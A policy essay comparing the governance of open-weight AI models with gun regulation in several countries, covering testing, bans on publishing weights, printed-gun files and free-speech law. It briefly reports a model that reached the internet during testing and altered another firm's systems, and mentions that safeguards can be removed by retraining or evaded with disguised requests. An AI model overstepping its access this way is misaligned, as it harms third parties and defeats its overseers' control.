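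Government bodies such as AISI would set the thresholds and tests with specialists in biology, chemistry and other fields. In mid-2025, when Özcan and colleagues wrote, each developer still set its own. Anthropic had flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially helpful for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, the Chinese company DeepSeek openly released an update of its R1 model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks measure different things from Anthropic's danger tests, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. The example still shows that one company's caution achieves little when another can openly release a comparable model.

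They also doubt that terms of use can control how people use open models. Meta's terms prohibited military uses of its open models, but people allegedly used the models for Chinese military purposes. Terms of use have no equivalent of the cantonal office, police force and criminal law behind a Swiss permit.

### American policy and the gap for open models

The United States has a voluntary pre-release review that apparently exempts open models. The review followed a June 2026 executive order and concerns the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. Three people familiar with the plan described the exemption to POLITICO (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes it as an exemption for open models made by US companies. Chinese open models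 seem to escape review too, since it concentrates on the top products of American developers. Outsiders couldn't check any of this because the White House still hadn't published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

MacCarthy (2026) argues against the exemption in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, using an example from Meta. During a security test, a testing company's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and the model altered another firm's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to require less testing of a model because its developer intends to give it to everyone.

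MacCarthy is one of the few people in this debate who bring up guns directly. In the essay, MacCarthy answers the slogan about outlaws by pointing out that governments around the world have banned guns "to the great improvement of public safety". MacCarthy wants to ban open models that fail their assessments, which is stricter than any Swiss rule on ordinary pistols.

A common objection is that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards in minutes, so criminals won't use the version that was tested. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for instance through further training, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. This is a better argument for safeguards than for testing. Testers could answer the objection more directly by removing the safeguards themselves and measuring what the model can do without them.

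Congress has also started to consider compulsory rules. In September, OpenAI asked it for national requirements based on a model's capabilities, including independent assessment and evaluations before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI also signed the industry letter in July, so it evidently doesn't consider such testing a "premature restriction". Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

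A power to block models could work like either kind of gun permit. It is shall-issue if the government publishes its tests and thresholds in advance and must allow any model that passes. It is may-issue if officials can block whatever they judge unsafe, and developers who criticise the government would then have reason to worry. An unpublished framework is worse still for developers, because nobody outside the process can know what counts as passing.

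### Judging the person and judging the product

Swiss law puts most of its conditions on the person. Two people can apply to buy the same pistol, and the canton can approve one and refuse the other. Amodei's tests, and most of the tiers in *Beyond the Binary*, put the conditions on the product. Once a model passes, anyone may download it, including people whom every Swiss canton would refuse a gun.

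Checking the product is therefore harder. A canton can let a hunter have a deadly rifle because it has checked that hunter's record. The testers of an open model have to consider what the worst downloader could do with it, so they may have to hold back a model that almost everyone would use well. But for someone who only wants to run a model, compulsory testing would be more liberal than Swiss gun law. Users wouldn't have to give their names or reasons, or show every five years that they still use the model, and there would be no list of owners for a later government to misuse.

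Switzerland has its own product test. Under the Swiss Federal Council's 2008 rules, when it was unclear whether a gun counted as an automatic weapon or a converted one, the federal weapons office had to examine the type. Nobody could buy, own, import or sell guns of that type until the examination had shown that they were legal. An approved type received a number, which had to be on each gun before it went on sale. This is quite close to what Amodei proposes for AI. But the Swiss examiners had to answer only a narrow technical question about a mechanism, and they could leave concerns about who would misuse the gun to the permit system.

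AI testers have a much vaguer question to answer, and experts disagree about how to frame it. Özcan and colleagues compare two American reports on AI and biological weapons. The National Academies of Sciences concentrated on specialised tools, such as those for designing proteins, and found that they could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, looked at general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level in biology. Both agreed that AI couldn't yet make a biological weapon without considerable human expertise, but the first report would probably persuade a reader to keep monitoring the technology, and the second to start preparing restrictions.

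Authorities can also review gun ownership after they have allowed it. The Swiss target shooter has to provide proof after five years, the canton can seize a gun after a conviction, and Czech owners now see a doctor twice as often as before. Testers can also re-examine a published model, but they can't recall the copies if they find a problem. Users can also change the model after it has been tested. Swiss law forbids owners to turn a semi-automatic gun into an automatic one, which takes tools and some skill. Anyone with the weights and some computing power can retrain an open model, and Özcan and colleagues report that even well-meaning users can weaken its safeguards by accident.

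Gated access comes closest to a Swiss permit, because it puts a condition on the person. A developer could ask applicants for an institution, a purpose and a secure computer, and refuse those who have none. However, each approved researcher receives a file that can be copied to anyone in the world, whereas a Swiss canton that misjudges one applicant puts one gun in the wrong hands. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later. A sandbox avoids this problem by keeping the file with the developer, but then the people using the model no longer have an open one.

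### The cost and reach of testing

Opponents of compulsory testing reply that it would favour large companies. A serious test needs specialists, a lot of computing and simulated networks like the ones AISI uses. It costs roughly the same whether the developer has 50 employees or 50,000, so it is a greater burden on the small one. Delay costs money too, especially for open developers, whose models are often attractive because they arrive only a few months after the best closed ones. A company that gives its model away also has no subscription income from it to cover the expense.

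It is reasonable to suspect self-interest in Amodei's position, since Anthropic sells closed models and already has a large testing staff, but that doesn't settle whether the tests are needed. The proposed exemption would spare most small developers for now, and anyone who can afford to train a model near the frontier can probably afford to test it. Governments could also pay for the tests, as the industry letter proposed for shared testing tools.

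Another way to lower the burden is to offer developers something in return. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights. In law, a safe harbour normally protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions. As with a shall-issue permit, the attraction is that a small developer can know in advance what it has to do.

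The exemption for less capable models may not last, however. If the threshold stays at a fixed level of dangerous ability, more and more small developers will come under the rule as the technology improves. Raising the threshold with the frontier would exempt models as dangerous as those that once exceeded it. A fixed threshold makes more sense for preventing harm, since a virus is no less dangerous when newer models are more capable.

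It is also hard to decide how to test models built on other models, such as the many variants of Qwen. Requiring a test for each one would stop hobbyists and small companies from doing harmless work, such as adapting a model to Finnish tax law, but exempting them all would let someone take a model that had just passed and train it on dangerous material. Regulators could reduce the problem by having testers try hard to increase the original model's dangerous abilities before it passes, and then leaving most adaptations alone. This would make the first test slower and more expensive, and the original developer would have to pay to test for risks that strangers might add later.

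The tests would also have to cover foreign developers. A Swiss canton has authority over its residents, so it can refuse a buyer wherever the pistol was made. Most of the leading open models come from China, and a foreign developer can publish weights without American approval. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it would suffer from them too. MacCarthy would make compliance a condition of selling or offering any model in the United States, open or closed, partly to give China a reason to join. Without such cooperation, compulsory American tests would mainly bind American developers.

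## The case for keeping the most dangerous class out of general circulation

Compulsory testing before release matters only if a model can fail, and officials must then decide what to do with models that fail. Some people would keep them out of general circulation, arguing that any permit system sometimes approves the wrong person and that even one mistake is unacceptable when a tool is dangerous enough. Most countries already treat machine guns this way. Australia, Britain and New Zealand also banned more ordinary types of gun after massacres, and Japan keeps nearly all guns from the public.

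### What four countries banned

In April 1996 a man with semi-automatic rifles killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks the Australian governments settled on the National Firearms Agreement. *What Happens When Guns Are Taken Away* (Ramchand and Saunders, 2021) lists its terms. The agreement banned semi-automatic rifles, semi-automatic shotguns and pump-action shotguns, with some exceptions for farmers and clay-target shooters. Other rifles and shotguns stayed legal for people with a firearm licence. Applicants had to take a safety course and give a "genuine reason" such as hunting or farm work. They also had to register every gun and get a separate permit for each one, with a 28-day wait. During a 12-month amnesty the government paid owners the market value of their banned guns.

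Britain banned most semi-automatic rifles in 1988, after a massacre in Hungerford. In March 1996 a man killed 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane with handguns he owned legally, and in 1997 Parliament banned almost all private handguns in England, Scotland and Wales. Owners handed in about 162,000 handguns for compensation. Shotguns and many rifles stayed legal with a police certificate. Recorded handgun crime in England and Wales more than doubled between 1997–98 and 2001–02, then fell. The ban probably didn't prevent the rise because criminals had mostly used illegal guns, which a buyback of licensed guns could not collect.

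In March 2019, a man who held a gun licence after flawed police vetting killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Within a month, Parliament banned most semi-automatic guns and large magazines but left bolt-action rifles and many low-powered semi-automatics legal under licence. A six-month buyback collected more than 56,000 guns. The country had no general register at the time, so the police couldn't tell how many banned guns remained in circulation.

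Japan bans guns by default and lists exceptions. Among civilians, only a few competitive shooters can own handguns. Someone who wants a shotgun for hunting or sport must pass a written examination, a shooting test, a medical check and a police investigation, and hunters normally wait ten years before they can have a rifle. Japan needed no modern buyback on the Australian scale because few civilians had guns. The ban doesn't stop people from making weapons, and in 2022 a man killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a homemade gun.

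### The evidence from Australia

Australia had bought back 659,940 guns by August 2001, roughly a fifth of the guns in the country. It collected another 68,727 handguns in 2003. According to Ramchand and Saunders, the share of households with a gun fell from 15.3 percent around the time of the ban to 6.2 percent in 2004–2005. The number of guns later rebounded more than the number of owners. A survey by the SSAA, an Australian shooters' association, found that 93 percent of members who had to surrender a gun soon bought at least one replacement. By 2017 Australians again had about 3.2 million registered guns, as many as in 1996, but a smaller share of the population held a licence.

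Deaths fell too, as these rates from Ramchand and Saunders show. The homicide figures leave out mass shootings.

| Deaths per 100,000 people | 1979 | 1996 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun suicide | 3.55 | 2.14 | 0.72 |
| Gun homicide | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Homicide by other means | 1.39 | 1.19 | 0.80 |

Gun deaths had already been falling for 17 years when the ban took effect, so researchers have to estimate how far they would have fallen without it. Simon Chapman's team at the University of Sydney compared the trends before and after. Pacific Standard's *Australian Example Suggests Gun Laws Work* reports that gun deaths averaged 3.6 per 100,000 people a year in 1979–1996 and 1.2 in 1997–2013. The yearly decline sped up from 3 to 5 percent, according to Honest History's *Australia’s gun laws stopped mass shootings and reduced homicides, study finds* (2016). But suicides and homicides by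 other means, which had been rising by 2.1 percent a year, also began to fall. People evidently didn't switch to other methods in large numbers, but the fall also suggests that something besides the gun law was reducing deaths, perhaps the national youth suicide strategy.

Leigh and Neill compared Australian states in *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* and found a much larger effect. They estimated that the buyback cut gun suicide by almost 80 percent, with the largest falls where people had handed in the most guns per head. Their estimate for gun homicide was less precise. Comparing states gives better evidence than a national trend, because a national suicide strategy wouldn't obviously help most in the states where people handed in the most guns. But Australia has only eight states and territories, and some have few gun deaths.

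Other researchers found little or no effect. Lee and Suardi, in *The Australian firearms buyback and its effect on gun deaths*, looked for sudden changes in the trend without fixing the date in advance, and found no large effect on gun homicide or suicide. Their test could miss a gradual effect, which one might expect from a buyback that took a year. Gilmour and colleagues, in *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide* (2018), found no extra fall in gun suicide among women and an upward shift in the trend among men. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), they thought that earlier and more comprehensive changes to gun law in 1991 had probably done more.

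Estimates of the ban's effect depend heavily on the method used. Ramchand and Saunders describe a check in which Ukert and colleagues applied Chapman's method to earlier years and found significant "effects" in several years from 1991 to 1994, before the agreement existed. Either the method is unreliable or earlier changes were already having some effect. *Declines in the Lethality of Suicide Attempts* also finds that suicide attempts with guns began falling before the buyback, though it still names reduced access to guns as the most plausible cause.

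Australia also has no close neighbour to compare it with, so Bartos and colleagues built an artificial Australia using weighted data from 28 other countries. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* reports that homicide fell significantly relative to this comparison, but suicide did not. Leigh and Neill's clearest result was for suicide, so two of the more careful studies differ on which deaths the policy prevented.

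The record on mass shootings is more striking but rests on few events. Australia had 13 shootings with at least five deaths between 1979 and the ban, and none from then until 2013. *A critical Response to "How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality"* objects that six of the 13 were sprees with two or three victims at a time, which were possible with any gun, and that in five of the other seven the killer used a type of gun that stayed legal. It also counts four more mass shootings since those studies came out. For Britain, it finds five shootings with four or more victims in the 37 years before the ban on semi-automatic rifles and four in the 36 years after, too few to show much.

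Ramchand and Saunders conclude that the strongest evidence is consistent with a reduction in gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women, but that other causes may explain part of any reduction. Even a clear effect would be hard to attribute to the ban alone, because rules on licensing, registration and storage were introduced at the same time.

### Bondi Beach and the new buyback

On 14 December 2025 two gunmen, a father and son, killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Sydney's Bondi Beach. The Jerusalem Post's *Gun buyback to begin after Bondi Beach massacre conducted with legal guns* describes the guns as legally obtained. The father had a recreational firearm licence and six registered guns. News reports identified some of the weapons as straight-pull guns, which a shooter reloads with a single back-and-forth movement of the bolt. They fire more slowly than a semi-automatic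 but faster than most traditional hunting rifles, and the 1996 agreement had left them legal.

New South Wales, the state where the attack happened, changed its law within two weeks. It limited most licence holders to four guns, with a higher limit for farmers and some sport shooters, and moved straight-pull guns into a stricter class. In January 2026 the federal parliament passed laws for a national buyback and tighter licence checks, according to The Jakarta Post's *Australia's capital to join gun buyback in response to Bondi Beach attack* (2026). The federal government shares the cost of the buyback with participating states.

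The buyback began in New South Wales on 2 November 2026, before the state had decided who could keep extra guns (Crosby, *Gun buyback starts before rules are set*, 2026). Owners get up to A$1,000 for a gun, and a second phase in early 2027 will pay up to A$10,000 for more valuable ones. In the first month, owners surrendered 1,949 guns and applied to surrender another 8,946 (Xinhua, *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme*, 2026). Together that is about 4 percent of the 274,000 guns the state could remove (Hawkesbury Gazette, *NSW Gun Laws Tighten as Massive Buyback Looms*, 2026). Only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory have joined. The other states have their own schemes or have refused to hold one.

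The state's police minister, Yasmin Catley, told a radio host that none of the surrendered guns would have been used in crime (Perez, 2026, *None of them*). The host asked what the buyback was for. The question is fair, but the father's guns would have looked just as harmless the day before the attack. The new limit would have made him give up two of his six guns, but that might not have saved anyone. The stricter class for straight-pull guns addresses the attack more directly.

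Australia's 1996 gun law shows how hard it is to define a banned class. Legislators based the ban on how a gun reloads, so gun makers could then sell fast-firing guns that the ban did not cover.

### Who would withhold model weights

The AI version of such a ban would forbid developers from publishing the weights of any model above a capability threshold. People could still use those models through a hosted service, much as visitors to a shooting range can fire a gun that never leaves the building. Most users only want a model's answers, so they would lose less than gun owners do under a ban.

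Few people argue for exactly this rule, but some come close. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that developers should not openly release some future models, at least at first, if the risks outweighed the benefits. MacCarthy would ban open models that fail a government assessment. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers that would withhold some weights. In a shorter essay, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel call for clear thresholds for open release.

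In an essay that Open Forum republished, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute likens open access to the most advanced models to giving all 8.3 billion people on Earth "very big guns". Wroe wants cautious deployment under elected governments but doesn't propose a particular threshold.

Amodei's July statement for Anthropic supports only the testing, though a compulsory test could still lead to a ban on publishing a particular model. Others who are more worried about AI don't see open models as the priority. danielms, who works for a company that hosts open models, wants to stop the development of more advanced AI but says in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (2026) that this doesn't require a ban on open weights.

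China may be moving closer to a threshold rule than the United States is. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect Beijing to let developers release basic models freely, review frontier models for security risks and keep the most sensitive ones for domestic use. That last tier would protect China's advantage as well as public safety, so it isn't quite the same as a rule meant only for public safety.

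Developers already make such decisions privately. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in 2025, it trained a version to carry out malicious tasks, to see how dangerous others could make the model. It concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than models already available, and published it. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that this standard becomes looser over time, because each release adds to what is already available. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

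### Whether a ban could work

*Where the Weight Lies* (Jennifer Tridgell, Chinmayi Sharma and John Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control the technology it depends on.

A ban could apply to users or to developers. The proposal that worried American technology companies in July would have stopped US businesses from using Chinese open models. This would have resembled a ban on possession, though police can find a rifle in a house more easily than a file on a private computer. An essay in Lawfare opposes such a ban. It describes a company under attack that ran an open model on its own machines and did in hours what usually took days, without sending sensitive data to anyone else. The Atlantic Council likewise wants the government to "regulate conduct,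 not code".

A ban on publication would be much easier to enforce because it would apply to only a few developers. Training a model near the frontier takes a great deal of computing power, and a developer that wants people to adopt its model has to announce it. The law would need to name the tests and give developers a way to appeal. It would also need to require good security, because a thief who posts the weights online does the same damage as a developer who publishes them. Finally, it would need to cover people who retrain a permitted model past the threshold, many of whom are much harder to find than the original developer.

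Cheung and Wang say the United States has no legal tools for regulating model weights after publication. Courts haven't settled whether weights count as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system of official approval should include free-speech protections however courts answer that question.

Australia's buyback reduced the number of guns in circulation because police destroyed the ones owners handed in. A buyback of model weights would not work, because someone could sell a copy to the government and keep the same file on another disk, and officials would have no way to check. A ban on publishing weights can therefore only work before a model's first release, and it leaves every model released earlier in circulation.

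The American machine-gun rule is a closer parallel than any buyback. Civilians can still buy machine guns registered by the 1986 cut-off. Because nobody can add to that stock, the price has risen to many thousands of dollars, which keeps most people from owning one. Freezing the stock of open models wouldn't have this effect, since another copy of an old model costs almost nothing. It would only stop the available models from getting more dangerous until another developer released a better one.

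Timing also makes a threshold rule for AI harder to pass. Australia, Britain and New Zealand all banned guns soon after a massacre, when voters were angry and the danger was obvious. An AI rule has to stop a release before anyone has used that model to hurt people, based on test results that the developer may dispute.

If officials withhold a model and it turns out to be safe, or defenders have had time to fix the weaknesses it could exploit, the developer can still release it later. Nobody can reverse a mistaken release this way. This is a good argument for withholding a model temporarily when the tests are unclear, but not for withholding it forever. Even a temporary delay would cost the developer money and deprive other people of the model's benefits in the meantime.

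### Power, research and other suppliers

Critics mainly fear that a threshold rule would give a few companies too much power. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", or using fear of AI to get rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Another critic in the article says Anthropic wants only itself and the US government to decide who may use very powerful AI. Wroe replies that nobody proposes giving governments unlimited access and everyone else none, and that the real alternative to unrestricted release is regulation by elected governments.

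That reply deals with authoritarian government better than with corporate power. A threshold rule for AI would leave people who use models above the threshold dependent on the provider's prices and its willingness to serve them. Australia's ban on semi-automatic rifles created no similar dependence, because it didn't leave one company renting the rifles to the whole country. A country without a leading AI developer would depend on foreign companies, and the public's 20 days without Fable showed how suddenly access can end. Governments could require providers to serve all lawful customers on equal terms, but that would complicate the rule and would not bind a foreign provider that stopped serving the country.

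Withholding weights also makes outside research harder. In the industry letter, Microsoft (2026) and its co-signers compare open models to open-source software, which many people can examine for faults. Wroe answers that security experts worry mostly about deliberate misuse, which outside tinkering doesn't prevent. Amodei thinks open weights are at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as to make them easier, and gives biology as an example of a field where attackers may have the advantage. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. Researchers could still study the most dangerous models in a sandbox, but the developer would decide what they could do there, even if they were investigating the developer's own claims.

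Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, urges the United States to develop safer open models so that it doesn't leave the field to China. An American ban on publication would make that harder, and Chinese developers could keep releasing their models. However, if Beijing starts to hold back its most capable models, the two governments might accept similar limits, and The Wire China (2026) calls open models an "unusually promising" subject for coordination. Until they agree, an American ban would mostly delay the spread of dangerous models, perhaps by only the few months that open models now trail closed ones.

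## The case that weights are files and not weapons

A ban on publishing weights would treat a dangerous model much like a machine gun. Some people think this is the wrong comparison because weights are information. They instead compare open models to software and digital designs, which governments have mostly failed to contain. *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, by the security engineer Alec Muffett, likens guarding weights to earlier attempts to control encryption, copied music and films, and the source code of Unix. AT&T, which owned the Unix operating system, gave universities the code only under strict legal terms, which people largely ignored. By about 1995, a free alternative, Linux, had made the secrecy pointless.

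Lawyers more often compare weights with digital gun designs, because both raise the question of whether the US Constitution protects computer code as speech. Gun designs also show what happens when governments try to control a dangerous file, because American governments have tried to restrict them since 2013.

### How weights differ from guns

Weights are almost free to copy, as Truth on the Market points out, and they have no serial number. Every copy of a release is identical, so a register like the Swiss one would have nothing to record.

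Most people use open models for harmless work, such as summarising documents or writing software, whereas the only real use of a gun design is to make a gun. In this way, an open model is more like a 3D printer. People use 3D printers to make toys, prosthetic limbs and aircraft parts, and a few use them to make guns.

Muffett's examples fit published weights better than unpublished ones. Many universities already held the Unix code, and millions of people already owned the music they copied, but the public has no copies of the best closed models. The examples are a good reason to doubt that anyone could withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they don't show that a developer can't keep a new model private.

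### Printable guns since 2013

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, published files for a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the US State Department ordered the group to take them down. It argued that posting the files online amounted to exporting weapons without permission, because foreigners could download them. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

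Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the order violated its right to free speech. The courts refused to suspend the order while the case continued. In 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to let the group publish. Several states sued to stop the release, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked it the day before it was due to begin. The administration later moved oversight of most gun exports to the Commerce Department, whose rules still require permission to post ready-to-print gun files online.

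For years, the federal order kept the best-known publisher from offering the files openly, although it didn't remove them and the government reversed its position halfway through.

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general told Defense Distributed to stop publishing gun files for the state's residents, and later that year the state legislature made it a crime to give such files to anyone who isn't a licensed gun manufacturer (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). The group complied at first, but according to AmmoLand's *Third Circuit Rules 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Not Protected Speech* (2026), it later resumed publishing with geographic restrictions and licence checks.

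In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that the First Amendment can cover computer code. It dismissed the case because Defense Distributed had failed to plead any "indicia of expressiveness", meaning facts to show that its gun files communicate ideas. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the decision improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code, as long as they can show that it is expressive.

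Both sides of the gun debate read more into the case than this. Everytown Law, which supports gun control, says the court confirmed that states may restrict files designed for unlicensed printing. The Second Amendment Foundation, in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), blames the dismissal largely on legal technicalities and perceived gaps in the evidence. The court refused a rehearing in April. In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", and said that appeals courts disagree. New Jersey can keep enforcing its law unless the justices take the case and overturn the ruling.

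New York went further in May 2026. The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files* (2026) reports that the state now bans selling or distributing gun design files, and bans possessing them for people who intend to make guns with them and have no manufacturer's licence. An AI law on the same pattern would punish someone who kept a model in order to attack a hospital, but not the model's other users. But the police would usually have to discover the plan first, and planning such an attack is already a crime.

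### Gun kits and printers

Most homemade guns in the United States have probably come from kits of nearly finished parts. For years companies sold these kits without serial numbers or background checks, on the theory that an unfinished gun isn't a gun. The federal government changed its rules in 2022 to treat many kits as firearms, and the Supreme Court upheld the change seven to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The majority considered how quickly and easily a buyer could turn a kit into a working weapon. One person who had never used such a kit had finished a gun in 21 minutes with common tools.

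The ruling interprets a federal statute on firearms, so it doesn't apply to AI or to gun files. Still, it shows how a law can deal with products that are almost weapons. The ruling was much easier to enforce than a ban on files, because the kit makers were companies that shipped physical goods to customers.

Lieb (2026) reports in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* that about a third of US states already restrict homemade guns without serial numbers, often called ghost guns. Eleven generally prohibit printed guns, and another six require serial numbers on them. These laws apply to the person who makes the gun. New York's 2026 law is the first to regulate the printer as well. Printers sold in the state will need technology that compares each design with a library of gun parts and refuses to print close matches. The requirement takes effect in 2029, or later if an expert group decides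 that the technology isn't ready.

California's governor signed a similar bill, AB 2047, in September 2026. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it "stops these weapons at the source" (*Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates*, 2026). But Morales (2026) explains in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* that the law exempts existing printers and that the duty depends on a technical standard that the standards body ASTM hasn't written. Stevenson (2026) predicts in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* that ASTM will never issue one, because harmless objects can have the same shapes as gun parts. Without a standard, the law would have no effect.

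Stevenson writes for the 3D-printing trade and dislikes these bills. However, an employee of Physna, which develops software for comparing shapes, told Lieb that the technology is ready. The Association of 3D Printing supports the two states' legislation, but its executive chairman says "it's not going to work".

There is a serious technical objection to requiring 3D printers to block gun parts. FOSS Force's *Dear Mr. District Attorney, Fight 3D Printed Guns the Right Way* (2025) compares printers with photocopiers, which can refuse to copy banknotes. A copier has to recognise only near-perfect copies of a few hundred known designs, while a printer would have to recognise every part of every gun somebody might design, including parts altered to fool it. A strict filter would also block harmless things. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Lieb that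 it might mistake a pipe or a wall hanger for a gun part. In *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder* (2026), Mir calls the New York rule a mandate for surveillance and censorship.

AI developers have much the same problem. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests sometimes refuse harmless ones, or answer dangerous ones that a user has disguised. Someone with their own printer or a copy of an open model also controls the whole system, so they can try to remove the filter.

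### How often printed guns turn up in crime

In 2017, American authorities recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in crimes and submitted them for federal tracing. In 2023, they submitted nearly 27,500. Lieb takes these figures from a Justice Department report, which says that criminals increasingly use printed guns but doesn't say how many of the 27,500 were printed. Many will have come from kits. Federal officials trace several hundred thousand guns a year, so even the 2023 figure is a small share. The rise may also be partly due to police learning to recognise and report these guns.

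The best-known American case is the killing of the UnitedHealthcare chief executive Brian Thompson in New York in December 2024. Police say the killer probably used a 3D-printed gun.

Few other countries have good counts of printed guns, partly because police often group them with other homemade guns. In 2014 a Japanese court sent a man to prison for two years for printing pistols, though he hadn't shot anyone. In 2019 a man attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with homemade guns, some with printed parts. His guns jammed repeatedly and he failed to get through the door, but he killed two people nearby. In 2023 a Finnish court convicted members of a far-right group who had printed guns. Police in Britain, Canada and Australia now find printed guns in raids fairly often. Rebels in Myanmar have used them against the military government.

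Printed guns seem to have caused few deaths compared with ordinary guns, even though the designs have been easy to find for more than a decade. This supports the view that a dangerous file can circulate without a disaster. But the reasons for the low number of deaths may not apply to AI. Most American criminals can get a factory-made gun more easily than they can print one, and people in countries with strict gun laws still have trouble getting ammunition.

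### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required permission, and posting it online could count as exporting. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, was under criminal investigation for three years after copies spread abroad. Supporters printed the program's code as a book, which they could legally export, and people overseas scanned it back into computers. The government dropped the investigation in 1996 and relaxed most of the export rules by 2000.

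Encryption's defenders had a stronger case than people who publish weights do. Strong encryption mainly protects its users, and online shopping and banking depend on it. The biggest drawback was that police and spies could read fewer messages. Criminals also used it, especially for ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays. But an encryption program doesn't break into the victim's network on its own, and the UK institute's hacking tests measure AI models' ability to do that.

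Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court after the State Department refused to let him publish his encryption program, Snuffle, or a paper describing it. As Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, an appeals court ruled for Bernstein, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the dispute ended before they did, when the government let Bernstein publish.

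The ruling therefore has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it. People in Silicon Valley remember it as establishing that "code is speech". Rozenshtein thinks it stands for the narrower claim that code can be speech, but a court still has to look at what the particular code does.

### Whether weights are speech

Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. A computer usually converts it into object code, a string of ones and zeros that hardly anyone reads. Rozenshtein argues that weights are more like object code. Even an expert can't tell what the billions of numbers mean without running the model or analysing it with other software. People share weights so that computers can use them, and in Rozenshtein's view that makes them functional.

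One could reply that weights do communicate something, since a researcher can learn how a model works by studying them. Rozenshtein answers with an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand somebody the lock, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If it did, the First Amendment would cover every object that anyone can learn from.

Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. People may have a right to use a model, just as the government couldn't ban a video game merely because its code is unreadable. But most people can use hosted models without having the weights. The First Amendment would also apply if someone published weights to protest AI regulation, though the government could still restrict publication if it had an important reason unrelated to the message.

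Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024) that the First Amendment protects a language model's weights. Paradis distinguishes the weights from the algorithms that run the model, which are instructions that governments can regulate fairly easily. The weights are data that represent a huge collection of human writing that the developer selected. The Supreme Court has protected editors who select and arrange other people's words, and Paradis sees no clear reason why that protection should disappear when a developer turns the selection into numbers. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC, so the choice of training data expresses a point of view. Paradis doesn't think it matters that people can't read weights directly,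 since they can't read the grooves of a compact disc either.

If Paradis is right, a law restricting the release of language models would have to pass strict scrutiny, a demanding test similar to the one in Montana's right-to-compute act. Paradis notes that governments sometimes pass strict scrutiny in national security cases. The argument covers only language models. It leaves out other models, such as those trained on protein folding, which are among the ones that worry biologists.

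Rozenshtein's argument is stronger for the abilities that governments most want to restrict. Selecting books and articles for training is something like editing, but developers also train models by having them attempt tasks such as programming and rewarding success. The skills a model learns this way are hard to describe as anybody's opinion. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect the readable algorithms but not the weights. The Third Circuit requires evidence of expressiveness, which would help a government that restricted weights, at least in the states that court covers.

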